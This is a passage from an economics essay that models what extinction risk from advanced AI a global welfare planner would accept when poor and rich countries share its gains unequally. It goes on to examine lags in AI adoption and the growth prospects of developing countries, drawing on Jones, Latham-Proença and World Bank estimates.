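In interviews that the AI company Anthropic published in 2026, people in low- and middle-income countries were more optimistic about AI than people in rich countries and less worried that it would take their jobs. The economist Daniel Björkegren, who cites these interviews in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, notes that fewer than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries are managers, technicians or professionals, compared with 41% in rich countries. That could explain some of the difference, since today's AI mostly threatens office work.

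This optimism is weak evidence about whether people would accept a risk of extinction. A person may be optimistic because they expect AI to help with their business or their children's schooling and have never heard that it might kill everyone. If someone thinks the danger is close to zero, their optimism doesn't show whether they would accept a 5% risk, let alone 30%. To find out, an interviewer would have to describe the growth, the chance of death and the alternative of waiting for a safer AI, and ask people to choose.

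It might be possible to do this well. Redfern and colleagues showed that people with little schooling can answer difficult questions about probability after some training. They also asked people to act as a decision-maker for their community and choose between programmes that saved lives and programmes that gave out cash. This avoided small probabilities and kept people's own shortages of cash from affecting their answers, and it gave broadly similar values. But some people always chose to save lives, however much cash was on offer, so their answers put no upper limit on the value of a life. They might also refuse to accept any extinction risk for the sake of growth, though none of the VSL studies above asked about extinction.

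Even a clear survey result would not be consent. A motorcycle taxi passenger accepts a risk for a benefit they will receive within the hour, and they could walk instead, but nobody can opt out of an AI that might kill everyone. If 70% of Kenyans said they would accept the gamble, the other 30% would still face it, as would every child too young to be asked. An AI company could not treat the 70% as permission, just as a factory could not pollute a village because its residents take risks on the road.

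The cutoff in Jones's models shows only whether a gamble would raise a person's expected wellbeing. A planner can use it to judge whether the gamble is good for that person, but not whether anyone has the right to take the gamble on their behalf. People who are poor or have little political power have particular reason to insist on this distinction.

### Whether this prices poor lives lower

Many find it offensive to value people's lives by what they can pay. Using an income elasticity of 1, Viscusi and Masterman put the average value of a statistical life (VSL) at $107,000 in low-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income ones. An official who used these figures to compare deaths would treat about sixty deaths in low-income countries as equal to one in a high-income country.

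The issue became a public dispute in 1995, when economists writing for the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, valued deaths from climate change in poor countries at a fraction of the value given to deaths in rich ones. Campaigners and delegates from developing countries protested, and their case was especially strong because rich countries had caused most of the warming.

Economists still disagree about whether the VSL should vary with income. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* uses a different VSL for each country by default, but accepts that a single value may be better for some shared problems, such as air pollution and climate change. Pega and colleagues vary the VSL with income and tell analysts to report separately how a policy affects rich and poor people. Everyone shares an extinction risk, so there is a good case for not weighing it in unadjusted dollars.

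The usual reply to the objection is that money and wellbeing are different measures. At an elasticity of 1, the person on $800 has a VSL of $200,000 and the average American has one of $10 million. But with log utility, a dollar adds fifty times as much to the poorer person's wellbeing. Fifty times $200,000 is $10 million, so the two lives have the same value in wellbeing. The person on $800 pays less for safety because giving up a dollar reduces their wellbeing more. The planner in the argument about AI adds up wellbeing, so the objection to adding up dollars doesn't apply.

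That reply works only if v is the same for both people, and in that case the poor tolerate no more risk. When everyone is on Jones's log utility curve, a year of life is worth 6 units of wellbeing to the American and 2.1 to the person on $800. The poorer person accepts more risk only because of this lower value. Someone who believes that a life on $800 a year contains as much wellbeing as a life on $40,000 should therefore reject premise 2 for log utility.

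Someone can accept the lower figure without thinking that poor people matter less. Poverty makes lives worse through hunger, illness and the deaths of children, and a measure of wellbeing that ignored this would give no reason to fight poverty. But using the figure to justify a higher extinction risk assumes that poor people have less to lose, and the studies of what they pay for safety are too few and too inconsistent to establish this.

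## What a planner for the whole world would accept

Suppose, despite those doubts, that a person on $8,000 a year would accept a much higher extinction risk than the average American. The highest risk acceptable to a planner who adds up everyone's expected wellbeing would then fall between their two limits, at a point that depends mostly on how much of the gain from AI reaches the poorer person.

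### Adding up countries

Let N be the number of people in a country and W₀ the utility each of them can expect over all future years without the AI. Let W₁ be the same total with the AI, if it kills nobody. If the AI kills everyone with probability δ, the planner should use it as long as

(1 − δ) × (sum of N × W₁) > sum of N × W₀

where each sum runs over all countries. The world cutoff is the risk at which the two sides are equal:

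world cutoff = 1 − (sum of N × W₀) ÷ (sum of N × W₁)

This is the formula Jones uses for the average American, with world totals in place of one person's utility. Each country also has its own cutoff, d = 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁, so its W₀ equals (1 − d) × W₁. Substituting that into the formula gives

world cutoff = (sum of N × W₁ × d) ÷ (sum of N × W₁)

The world cutoff is therefore an average of the national cutoffs, with each country weighted by its population times its welfare after a successful AI. An average can't lie outside the numbers that go into it, so the planner always ends up between the most cautious country and the boldest one. (This assumes that W₁ is positive everywhere, which is why the example below uses a person on $8,000 and not one on $800.)

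Climate economics has a close parallel. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, proves that if the whole world must have one carbon price, the planner's choice lies between the prices the rich North and the poorer South would each pick. A planner who gave all the weight to one region would choose that region's preferred price, so a planner who gives both some weight chooses a price in between.

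Adding up utilities is a choice, but a well-known argument supports it. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a planner who handles risk consistently and never opposes something that is better in expectation for everyone must in effect maximize a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents*, a 2021 paper on choosing for people who differ in their attitudes to risk, calls this a key result in utilitarian economics. The theorem leaves the weights open, so equal weights need the further premise that everyone's wellbeing counts the same.

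### Two groups and one AI

In a hypothetical world, 15% of people live in a rich country and consume as much as the average American. The other 85% live in a poor country on $8,000 a year, a fifth as much. Curvature is 2, consumption would grow by 2% a year without the AI, and the planner discounts the future by 2% a year, a rate that includes ordinary mortality. The AI either kills everyone on the first day or makes consumption unlimited.

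The totals without the AI are the same as in Jones's second model, and the most that anyone can reach is 350.

| | Without AI | With AI, if it goes well | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average American | 325 | 350 | 7% |
| Person on $8,000 | 225 | 350 | 36% |
| World average | 240 | 350 | 31% |

If everyone shares in the gains, the planner accepts a risk of up to 31%, more than four times what the rich country would accept for itself. That is close to the poor country's own cutoff, because most people live there.

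Now suppose the AI makes only the rich country richer. The person on $8,000 stays at 225 even if all goes well, so the world average rises only from 240 to 243.75. The cutoff is then 1 − 240 ÷ 243.75, or about 1.5%, which makes the planner far more cautious than the rich country.

Between these extremes, the planner accepts a higher risk than the rich country only if the poor receive more than about a seventh of the welfare they could gain. The world cutoff is an average of the two countries' cutoffs, so it exceeds the rich country's 7% only if the poor country's cutoff does. For that, the person on $8,000 needs a total of more than 242.3 with the AI, a gain of 17.3 out of a possible 125. The relative size of the two countries doesn't change this threshold, but it does affect how far the world cutoff is from 7%.

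A seventh is easy to reach at this curvature. An immediate 16% rise in consumption, from $8,000 to about $9,300, followed by ordinary growth of 2% a year, would be enough, even if Americans became infinitely rich in the meantime.

The 85% and the fivefold gap are round numbers. According to Lang, the South had 3.7 times as many people as the North in 2023, and the North had 3.2 times the South's income per person. If we use those ratios and keep the North at American consumption, the world cutoff with shared gains is 20%, and the poor must get about a quarter of their possible gain before the planner would accept more risk than the rich country.

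### How much depends on the curve

The curvature of the utility function matters more than the choice of countries. The next table assumes 10% growth instead of unlimited consumption so that it can include log utility. The last column shows the share of their possible welfare gain that the poor must receive before the planner would accept more risk than the rich country would.

| Curvature (γ) | Rich country's cutoff | World cutoff, gains shared | World cutoff, only the rich gain | Share the poor must receive |
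|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 42% | 10% | 77% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 27% | 3.8% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 23% | 2.1% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 23% | 1.0% | 14% |

The share in the last column is the same for any rate of growth the AI might bring, because faster growth raises both countries' gains in the same proportion. At Freeman and Groom's 1.25, the poor need half of their possible gain instead of a seventh. If the AI gave Americans unlimited consumption, the consumption of the person on $8,000 would have to rise about eighteenfold, to $142,000 a year, instead of by 16%.

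Studies of what people pay for safety point to an even higher threshold. If the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, both countries have the same cutoff for the same percentage growth. The planner would then agree with the rich country if the gains were fully shared and would be more cautious otherwise. So the planner is much bolder in the first example only if the utility curve bends sharply between $8,000 and $40,000, and the evidence for such a bend is weak. The finding that unshared gains make the planner more cautious does not require this bend.

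### Deaths abroad and gains abroad

A government that considers only its own citizens ignores that people abroad would also die if the AI kills everyone, and may become richer if it goes well. Counting those deaths lowers the cutoff, while counting the gains raises it.

To separate the two effects, it helps to write the cutoff as

gain from the AI ÷ (gain from the AI + welfare without the AI)

If the AI works, people get the gain, and if it doesn't, they lose the welfare they would have had without it. Both amounts in the table are averages over the world population, again calculated with unlimited consumption and a curvature of 2.

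| What the rich country's government counts | Gain | Welfare without AI | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own citizens only | 3.75 | 48.75 | 7% |
| Also deaths abroad | 3.75 | 240 | 1.5% |
| Also gains abroad, but not deaths | 110 | 48.75 | 69% |
| Both | 110 | 240 | 31% |

The third row shows a mistake that is easy to make in a speech. The speaker defends a risky AI because it could lift billions of people abroad out of poverty, but counts only the deaths it might cause in their own country.

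At a 5% risk, the rich country's government would go ahead, since each American's expected utility rises from 325 to 332.5. If the gains stay in the rich country, the planner would refuse, because expected utility falls from 225 to 213.75 for each person on $8,000, and there are almost six of them for every American. If everyone shares the gains, expected utility for each of these people rises to 332.5, and the planner would accept.

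If the risk rises to 20% and the gains are shared, the planner and the rich country's government swap positions. The planner accepts because each person on $8,000 goes from 225 to 280, but the rich country's government would refuse because each American drops from 325 to 280.

Neither effect depends much on the number of people. If all eight billion people lived on $40,000 and would all gain equally, the world cutoff would be 7%, the same as for a single American, because population cancels out as it did in Jones's first model. The extra lives multiply the possible gains and losses equally, so in this model a gamble with eight billion lives doesn't call for more caution than a gamble with one, as people sometimes argue it does. Including foreigners changes the cutoff only if they would gain or lose in different proportions from Americans.

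Counting the poor equally tends to make a planner more careful about climate change. In Lang's simulations, it raises the best worldwide carbon price by about 15%, mainly because Africa, the poorest region in the model, suffers the greatest damage for its size and would choose a carbon price more than twice as high as the United States would. With AI, the poor country's cutoff may be 36% or zero, depending on whether it shares in the gains, so counting its people equally can make the planner more or less careful.

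### Extra priority to the worse off

A planner can give the worse off the extra priority that prioritarians favour by transforming each person's wellbeing before adding it up, for example by taking its square root. Raising one person's wellbeing from 100 to 121 then counts as much as raising another's from 400 to 441.

This may make the planner bolder, since the poor have more to gain, but that depends on whether the planner applies the square root before or after taking expectations. *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (Adler 2025) examines this choice at length. In the *ex ante* approach, the planner calculates each person's expected wellbeing and then applies the square root. In the *ex post* approach, the planner applies the square root to each person's wellbeing in every possible outcome and then takes the expectation.

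In the example with shared gains, the ex ante approach raises the world cutoff slightly, from 31.4% to 31.8%. It gives more weight to people on $8,000 because their prospects are worse, but they already made up most of the total. The ex post approach lowers the cutoff to 17% because it gives enormous weight to people with no wellbeing left to come, which includes everyone, rich and poor, in the outcome where the AI kills them all.

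Adler prefers the ex post approach. In his example, under one policy a coin toss decides which of two people, Lillian and Maya, ends up with a wellbeing of 70 and which with 30. Another policy gives each of them very slightly less than 50. An ex ante planner picks the coin toss, because it gives each woman an expected wellbeing of 50. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the planner will regard the result as worse than the near-equal one. Adler thinks this is a serious flaw, because the planner knows that a fully informed adviser would recommend the near-equal policy and chooses the coin toss anyway.

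The ex post approach can also, awkwardly, reject a gamble that improves everyone's prospects. If everyone lives on $8,000 and the risk is 25%, each person has better prospects with the AI (262.5) than without it (225), but the ex post planner would still refuse because the cutoff there is only 20%. Everyone in this world is equally well off, so the extra caution comes from an additional dislike of risk, not from concern for the poor. It breaks Harsanyi's condition that the planner should never oppose what is better in expectation for everyone. Adler accepts this, arguing that such agreement carries less force when it exists only because nobody knows how things will turn out.

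These figures count only future wellbeing. Adler's own method ranks whole lives, so it would also count the good years someone had already lived, such as sixty for an older person. This would make the ex post planner somewhat less cautious.

Under the most extreme form of priority, a planner considers only the worst-off person. Growiec and Prettner list this goal, based on the philosopher John Rawls's ideas, among several that a powerful AI might pursue on humanity's behalf. Such a planner would adopt the poor country's cutoff, which is 36% if that country shares in the gains and zero if it doesn't.

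### Weights that cancel marginal utility

Many climate models give rich people's wellbeing more weight. They multiply each person's utility by a Negishi weight, 1 ÷ u′(c), which is the inverse of that person's marginal utility, so that an extra dollar counts the same whoever receives it. At a curvature of 2, the person on $8,000 gets a weight of 1/25 and the American gets a weight of 1.

With weights fixed at today's consumption, the world cutoff is 12% if everyone shares the gains and 6% if only the rich country does. Although the poor country is heavily discounted, including it raises the cutoff in the first case and lowers it in the second. The threshold of a seventh does not change, because a positively weighted average of the two countries' cutoffs cannot exceed the rich country's when the poor country's is lower.

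Climate modellers adopted the weights partly to simulate competitive markets. Takashi Negishi had proved that one can find the outcome of such a market by maximizing a suitably weighted sum of utilities. The modellers also wanted to avoid a result they thought politically unrealistic. *Negishi Welfare Weights* (Stanton, 2009) explains that a model that maximized global welfare without the weights would recommend equalizing income across regions, whereas the weights preserve the existing distribution.

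Lang reviews the objections to the weights, including the ethical one that they treat human welfare as more valuable in richer places. The models are also inconsistent, because they apply diminishing marginal utility when comparing a person today with a richer person in the future but cancel it when comparing two people alive now. Defenders reply that the weights only describe what markets would do and carry no moral claim. That is a fair defence for a model of energy markets, but it is hard to see how it could extend to AI, because nobody buys or sells extinction risk and so there is no market outcome to simulate.

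A different defence starts from rights. Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026) show in *Coase Meets Negishi* that different views of who owns the atmosphere, from a right to pollute to a right to no pollution, justify different welfare weights. The same question of who holds the right arises with AI, and the answer does not follow from the utility curve. If companies have a right to build whatever they like, people who object would have to pay them to stop, but if everyone has a right not to face the danger, the companies would have to compensate billions of people before switching anything on.

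Real governments usually give foreigners some weight, but less than citizens. Anthoff and Tol (2010) argue in *On international equity weights and national decision making on climate change* that the usual global weights don't suit a national government, because they don't count damage at home at its domestic value. They propose four alternatives (sovereignty, altruism, good neighbour and compensation) that differ in how much the government cares about foreigners and how far it is liable for harming them. The four lead to radically different estimates of the damage from carbon emissions.

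A little concern for foreigners has a large effect in the AI example too. A government that gave each foreigner a tenth of the weight of a citizen would have a cutoff of 17% if the gains were shared and 5% if they were not.

| Way of adding up | Cutoff, gains shared | Cutoff, only the rich gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 31% | 1.5% |
| Priority, ex ante (square root) | 32% | 1.3% |
| Priority, ex post (square root) | 17% | 0.7% |
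| Only the worst-off count | 36% | 0% |
| Negishi weights | 12% | 6% |
| Foreigners count a tenth as much | 17% | 5% |
| Rich country only | 7% | 7% |

A planner using any method that gives the poor country some weight would accept more risk than the rich country would in the first column, and less in the second. Someone who can't decide between these methods can still learn a lot by finding out who would gain.

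### The planner does not exist

No such planner exists. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few people, such as political leaders or the heads of AI companies, will probably make the decision for everyone. Judging by these people's public conduct, they describe them as unusually willing to accept existential risk. If so, one can't predict what will happen by calculating what would be best for the world.

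The planner's calculation can still expose a bad argument. Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity at roughly 10% to 25%. At a curvature of 2, that whole range is above what the rich country should accept, even for unlimited consumption. It is below the world cutoff of 31% if everyone shares the gains, but many times the cutoff of 1.5% if only the rich country gains. At those odds, the economic case for going ahead would depend almost entirely on gains to people in poorer countries. An executive who made that case would need to show that the gains will reach them, rather than rely on a general hope that growth spreads.

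A curvature of 1.25 and 10% growth would weaken this criticism, because the rich country's own cutoff would be 17%, in the middle of the range. But the interests of the poor could then justify going beyond 17% only if the executive promised them more, about half of what they could gain.

The exercise may be most useful to governments of poorer countries. They may have some say over whether the gains reach their people, even though they have little influence over whether anyone builds the AI and may be tempted to leave the debate to the United States and China. At a 5% risk, the person on $8,000 ends up with an expected 332.5 if the gains arrive and 213.75 if they don't. Until their government has reason to expect a share, it should side with those who want the AI stopped.

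## Whether AI-driven growth will reach poor countries

In 1800, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth. Industrial technologies did reach Mali, but so late that it remains much further behind Britain than it was before the Industrial Revolution. In Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), Rafael Latham-Proença uses this history to consider what would happen if AI sped up growth again. Latham-Proença, who makes grants to help poor countries catch up, expects AI to make those countries much richer eventually but to leave them further behind at first.

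### Tasks that pass from people to machines

The model treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing taxes. Either a person or a machine can do each one. If f is the share of tasks that machines do, the economy's output is

Y = (K ÷ f)^f × (A × L ÷ (1 − f))^(1 − f)

where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers and A how productive each worker is. The economy needs every task, so extra machines in the automated tasks can't fully make up for a shortage of people in the others. As machines take over more tasks, that shortage matters less. Machines can also build more machines, so growth speeds up.

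In the central case of *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a technical note on the model, machines take over every remaining task in rich countries within 15 years, and growth there rises from 2% a year to 18%. The 18% comes from another economic model of full automation, and Latham-Proença does not offer it as a forecast.

A business gives a task to a machine once the machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Machines keep getting cheaper, so poor countries go through the same change as rich ones, but later. Suppose the cost of machine work halves every h years, and the cost of machines relative to workers is R times higher in the poor country. The adoption lag is then

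lag = h × log₂ R

If costs halve every three years and the ratio is ten times higher, the lag is about ten years.

Low wages are one cause of the lag. In one of Latham-Proença's examples, an employer can replace a worker with a robot for $50,000 a year, including upkeep and power. In Seattle, where the worker earns $65,000, the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker earns $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000. Even if the robot's cost halved every three years, it would take 14 years to fall to the Lilongwe wage. The example overstates the difference somewhat, because workers in poor countries often get less done in a year, but employers do choose workers over machines where wages are low. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), machines that cut and sew clothes have existed for decades, but factories in Bangladesh, Cambodia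 and Vietnam seldom use them because workers are cheaper.

Machines also cost more to buy and run in poor countries. Firms there pay higher interest rates, and an AI boom could raise those rates further by drawing savings to rich countries. Fewer than half of people in low-income countries have electricity, and only about a quarter have the internet. Skilled managers and engineers are scarce too. Zambia would have to build a car factory before it could install robots in one, while Chinese car factories already have many robots and can easily add more.

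The kind of work people do is another cause of the lag. AI is better at office work than at physical work, and rich countries have far more banking, law and software to automate, while Mali has more farming and mining. Latham-Proença leaves this out of the lag equation because it concerns which tasks an economy contains rather than what each one costs. So the first wave of AI could do even less for poor countries than the model implies.

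### Whether ten years is the right lag

The best evidence on the length of the lag comes from the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. Latham-Proença calculates from their figures that slow countries got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years later.

These figures measure when a technology arrives, not how much people use it. Comin and Mestieri found that, on average, countries outside the West used technologies 47% as intensively as Western countries. This gap has widened over time, even as new technologies have arrived sooner. Latham-Proença adds a few years to account for the gap, which brings the lag to ten years, but treats 15 and 20 years as serious possibilities.

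AI is reaching poor countries faster than earlier technologies did. The World Bank estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But traffic is a poor measure of growth, because even heavy use may add little to output. For example, Latham-Proença has a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time for advice on trading cryptocurrency.

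### How a fixed lag becomes a wider gap

Faster growth widens the income gap between two countries on the same growth path, even if the poorer one stays the same number of years behind. When incomes grow at 2% a year, a country ten years behind is 18% poorer. At 18% a year, it is 83% poorer.

To find out what the lag costs, Latham-Proença compares two futures for the same group of poor countries, one in which AI raises their growth at once and one in which it does so D years later. If b is the number of points that AI adds to annual growth, then

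log (income without the lag ÷ income with the lag) = the sum of b over the last D years

The ratio keeps growing until the late adopters also get the full boost, then stays at e^(b × D). In the central case, the boost b is 16 percentage points and the delay D is 10 years, so the ratio is e^1.6, or about 4.95. After 25 years, the late adopters' incomes are about a fifth of what they would have been with immediate adoption.

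In Latham-Proença's model, income per person in poor countries after 25 years is nearly three times what it would have been without AI, even if AI's boost to growth comes ten years late. The model starts these countries at $4,200 per person and assumes 2.5% growth without AI. After 25 years, income per person is about $7,800 without AI, $22,000 with the ten-year delay and $108,000 if the boost comes at once. The loss from the delay is therefore about $86,000 per person.

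The fivefold difference depends on extremely fast growth in rich countries. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4% to 5% more reasonable. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, includes an extreme scenario in which US growth reaches 15% by 2030 and a modest one in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The next table shows the loss from a ten-year lag at various growth rates.

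| Growth in rich countries with AI | Income without the lag ÷ income with it |
|---|---|
| 18% (Latham-Proença's central case) | 5.0 |
| 10% (Jones's assumption) | 2.2 |
| 7.7% (machines take over only half the remaining tasks) | 1.8 |
| 5% (top of Moll and Imas's range) | 1.35 |

The model stops after 25 years. If growth then stayed high everywhere, the difference would be permanent. If the boom was temporary, poor countries would keep growing quickly after rich ones had slowed down, and the difference would disappear. Latham-Proença also worries that countries or groups that get far ahead early might use their power to stay ahead for good.

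### What 115 million lives means

According to Coefficient Giving, each year poor countries cut from the lag is worth as much as saving 115 million lives. This comparison expresses the value of extra income and is not a forecast of deaths.

The organisation values a 1% rise in one person's income for one year at 500 of its own accounting dollars, however rich or poor the person is. It values saving a life at 3.3 million. Cutting the lag from ten years to nine for the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China is worth 381 trillion of these dollars, equivalent to saving 115 million lives. The loss from the whole ten-year lag is equivalent to 1.86 billion lives, and halving the lag would avoid about 40% of that loss.

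The figure is so large because the model combines very fast growth with billions of people. It does not show that a given percentage of growth does more good in Mali than in the United States, because valuing every 1% equally is the same as using log utility. At a curvature of 1.25, each 1% would be worth more to poorer people, and the loss from the lag would be even larger.

The exchange rate between lives and income also fits Jones's model fairly well. A healthy year of life counts as much as two units of log income, compared with 2.1 on Jones's log curve for a person living on $800 a year.

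### What economists expect from today's AI

The World Bank estimates that AI could automate 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in rich ones. It could make workers meaningfully more productive in another 16.2%, close to the 18.7% in rich countries. Having fewer jobs to automate makes poor countries safer from disruption, but it also gives them less to gain in Latham-Proença's model, where automation drives growth.

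The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in rich countries as in developing ones if adoption and the mix of jobs stay as they are. About two-thirds of that difference comes from wider adoption in rich countries. This is mildly encouraging, because governments can speed up adoption more easily than they can change the mix of jobs. In the most optimistic forecast for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in rich countries and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing countries would still grow faster, but AI would add only a third as many percentage points to their growth as to that of rich countries.

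Adoption looks more equal in surveys of businesses. About a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand use AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. However, the survey covered only registered firms with at least five workers, and more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed. Firms that use chatbots also don't always benefit. When small business owners in Kenya got an AI adviser on WhatsApp, it helped only those whose businesses were already doing well, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow.

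Fan and Nguyen (2026), economists at the IMF, used data on how people in different countries use Anthropic's AI to estimate how much labour cost it saves, and in which occupations. In developing economies, nearly all the estimated savings came from a small group of professionals. The data cover only one company's users up to February 2026, and the pattern may not hold for AI that works through cheap phones or farm machinery. But it suggests a country's average income could rise while most people notice little change.

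Other forecasts are also modest. *AI and the global productivity divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the OECD, warns that poorer countries may benefit less because they have few of the knowledge-intensive services where most of the gains occur. Coefficient Giving cites an IMF scenario in which high adoption raises GDP in sub-Saharan Africa by about 4% over ten years, or less than half a percentage point a year. These studies mostly concern AI that helps with particular tasks, so they can't rule out a boom from AI that does nearly all tasks.

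Björkegren, who also wrote *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (2026) with David Lagakos and Mitchell VanVuren, explains why more capable AI might not solve the problem. He asks how much an economy gains from an extra unit of intelligence. Better predictions can help a firm with detailed sales records and a team of analysts decide what to stock in each shop, but they are less useful to a market trader who keeps no records. Poor countries would still benefit from inventions made elsewhere, such as new medicines, but AI that helps knowledge workers would tend to benefit the countries with the most of them.

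### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

Optimists reply that expertise is most valuable where it is scarce. Another radiologist helps a district that has none far more than it would help Boston. Latham-Proença gives the example of a Nigerian firm that can't run a chemical plant because it can't find chemical engineers. AI might supply the missing knowledge and let the firm skip years of training and recruitment.

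Getting that knowledge could also be very cheap. Björkegren and colleagues studied about 500 teachers in Sierra Leone and found, according to OpenAI, that getting an answer from AI cost 98% less than loading a web page, because the answer used much less data.

Professions may also resist AI less in poor countries. In a rich country, doctors, lawyers and unions can press for rules that keep AI out of their work. In a poor country, a district may have no lawyers for AI to replace, and the government may be too weak to enforce such rules. If rich countries restricted AI heavily, poor ones could adopt it first in some fields. Latham-Proença finds this plausible but doubts that it would outweigh expensive machines and unreliable power. He expects competition between the United States, China and Europe to discourage strict regulation, and thinks that if rich democracies did hold back, the Gulf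 states or Russia would be better placed to benefit than the poorest countries.

These arguments are strongest for advice and information. A chatbot can tell a farmer which disease is killing the maize, but the farmer may be unable to afford the treatment. The Nigerian firm would still need to pay for the chemical plant and keep it supplied with electricity. The World Bank's suggestion of a century's progress in a decade may prove right for some medical or teaching problems, but its most optimistic forecast is an extra 0.8 percentage points of growth a year, which would make incomes only about 8% higher after ten years than they would otherwise be.

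### How poor countries could lose outright

In Latham-Proença's model, poor countries cannot end up poorer than they would have been without AI, because they eventually get the same boost as rich countries and the model leaves out trade and flows of money between countries. Those omissions matter because many poor countries depend on selling cheap labour to the rest of the world, directly or in the form of goods.

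Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, that labour-saving AI may undo what developing countries have gained from globalisation. Suppose a country exports shirts at $10 each, and robots in rich countries can then make them for $6. The country will earn less abroad, whether it matches that price by accepting lower wages or profits or loses its customers. Robots may also make its imports cheaper, so whether it ends up poorer depends on which fall further, its export prices or its import prices.

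The longer-term damage could be greater. Most countries that caught up with the West first used low wages to win export orders, then invested the profits in better machines. *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development*, a 2026 Rethink Priorities essay, argues that automation in rich countries erodes that low-wage advantage. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of Latham-Proença's post, thinks this might permanently stop poor countries from completing the change that is only delayed in the model. Electricity still hasn't reached everyone in much of the world, more than a century after rich countries adopted it.

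Latham-Proença accepts that his assumption that benefits will eventually be equal is probably too optimistic. In a later post, *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026), he writes that the growth model based on labour-intensive exports will probably stop working. He advises poor countries to help their firms acquire AI-powered machines, because whoever owns the robots will get the income from them.

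Savings could also leave poor countries. If AI makes investment in rich countries far more profitable, savers in poor countries will invest there instead, and local firms and governments will have to pay more to borrow. A poor country might then build fewer roads and factories than it would have without AI. Data centres could push up energy prices too.

Some poor countries would gain from the same boom, because robots and data centres need copper, cobalt and other minerals, and richer foreigners may take more holidays abroad. But Rethink Priorities warns that mineral wealth has often led to corruption and conflict instead of broad growth. A mine can also earn a great deal while employing few people.

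There is little evidence so far that AI is hurting whole countries. The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries on one large freelance platform fell by 39% in 2025, mainly in occupations that AI can easily replace. Other studies suggest that AI increases outsourcing or has no measurable effect on it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, thinks growth based on exporting services such as call centres is finished, but also that few countries could have copied India's success with it. If so, AI would do the most damage to countries that already depend on such work, including the Philippines. Countries that hoped to industrialise by making clothes or toys would lose a future opportunity, which is harder to see in the data.

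### How much of the gain would arrive

In Jones's second model, people take the extinction risk on the first day, so a lag delays the gain but not the danger. If growth speeds up D years late, a poor country's gain in welfare shrinks to

full gain × e^(−(r + (γ − 1) × g₀) × D)

where r is the discount rate and g₀ is baseline growth, both 2%. At a curvature of 1.25, the country loses about 2.5% of its gain for every year of lag. A ten-year lag leaves it with 78%.

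At 10% growth, a ten-year lag makes incomes 2.2 times lower than they would otherwise have been. Jones assumes that the faster growth lasts forever, so people who wait ten years for it still enjoy most of the benefit, and their loss is smaller than the income figure might suggest. If the boom lasted only a few decades, many people could die before their country caught up.

The next table returns to the world in which 15% of people live in a rich country and 85% live on $8,000 a year. AI raises growth in the rich country from 2% to 10%, and curvature is 1.25. The rich country's own risk cutoff is 17%, and the planner accepts a higher risk only if the poor country receives at least about half of its possible gain.

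| What happens to growth in the poor country | Share of the possible gain it receives | World cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 10% at once | 100% | 27% |
| Rises to 10% after 10 years | 78% | 23% |
| Rises to 10% after 20 years | 61% | 19% |
| Rises at once, but by only a third as much | 47% | 16% |
| Stays at 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Falls to 1.5% | −12% | 0% |

Latham-Proença's ten-year lag therefore makes the planner more careful, but not more careful than the rich country. The lag would have to exceed 27 years for the planner to be more careful than the rich country. This threshold rises to 49 years at a curvature of 2 and falls to 13 years with log utility.

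A permanently smaller boost is worse than a delayed one. The fourth row matches the World Bank's forecast, in which AI adds a third as many percentage points to growth in developing countries as in rich ones. The result would be similar if poor countries followed Latham-Proença's path but automated only half of their remaining tasks. In that case, the planner is slightly more cautious than the rich country at a curvature of 1.25 and much more cautious with log utility.

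Fan and Nguyen's finding suggests that the share could be lower still. If a tenth of people in the poor country got 10% growth and everyone else stayed at 2%, the country would receive a tenth of its possible gain. In practice, the share would be even smaller, because the professionals who benefit are already better off than their neighbours, so each percentage gain does slightly less for them.

Even modest losses of the kind Korinek and Stiglitz describe could eliminate the net benefit of AI. If AI permanently lowered growth in the poor country by half a percentage point, the harm to its people would cancel out the rich country's entire gain from 10% growth. A planner would then have no reason to switch the AI on, even if it carried no risk of extinction.

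## Whether poor countries could gain as much at lower risk

AI-driven growth in poor countries can justify an extinction risk only if those countries could not gain as much at lower risk. Rich countries could send them money or help them make better use of existing AI. Everyone could also wait for more powerful AI until researchers have made it safer.

### Sending money

In the two-group world, 15% of people live on $40,000 a year and 85% live on $8,000. If they shared their consumption equally, everyone would have $12,800, or 0.32 of the American average. At a curvature of 2, each person's total future welfare would be

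350 − (1 ÷ 0.32) ÷ 0.04 = 272

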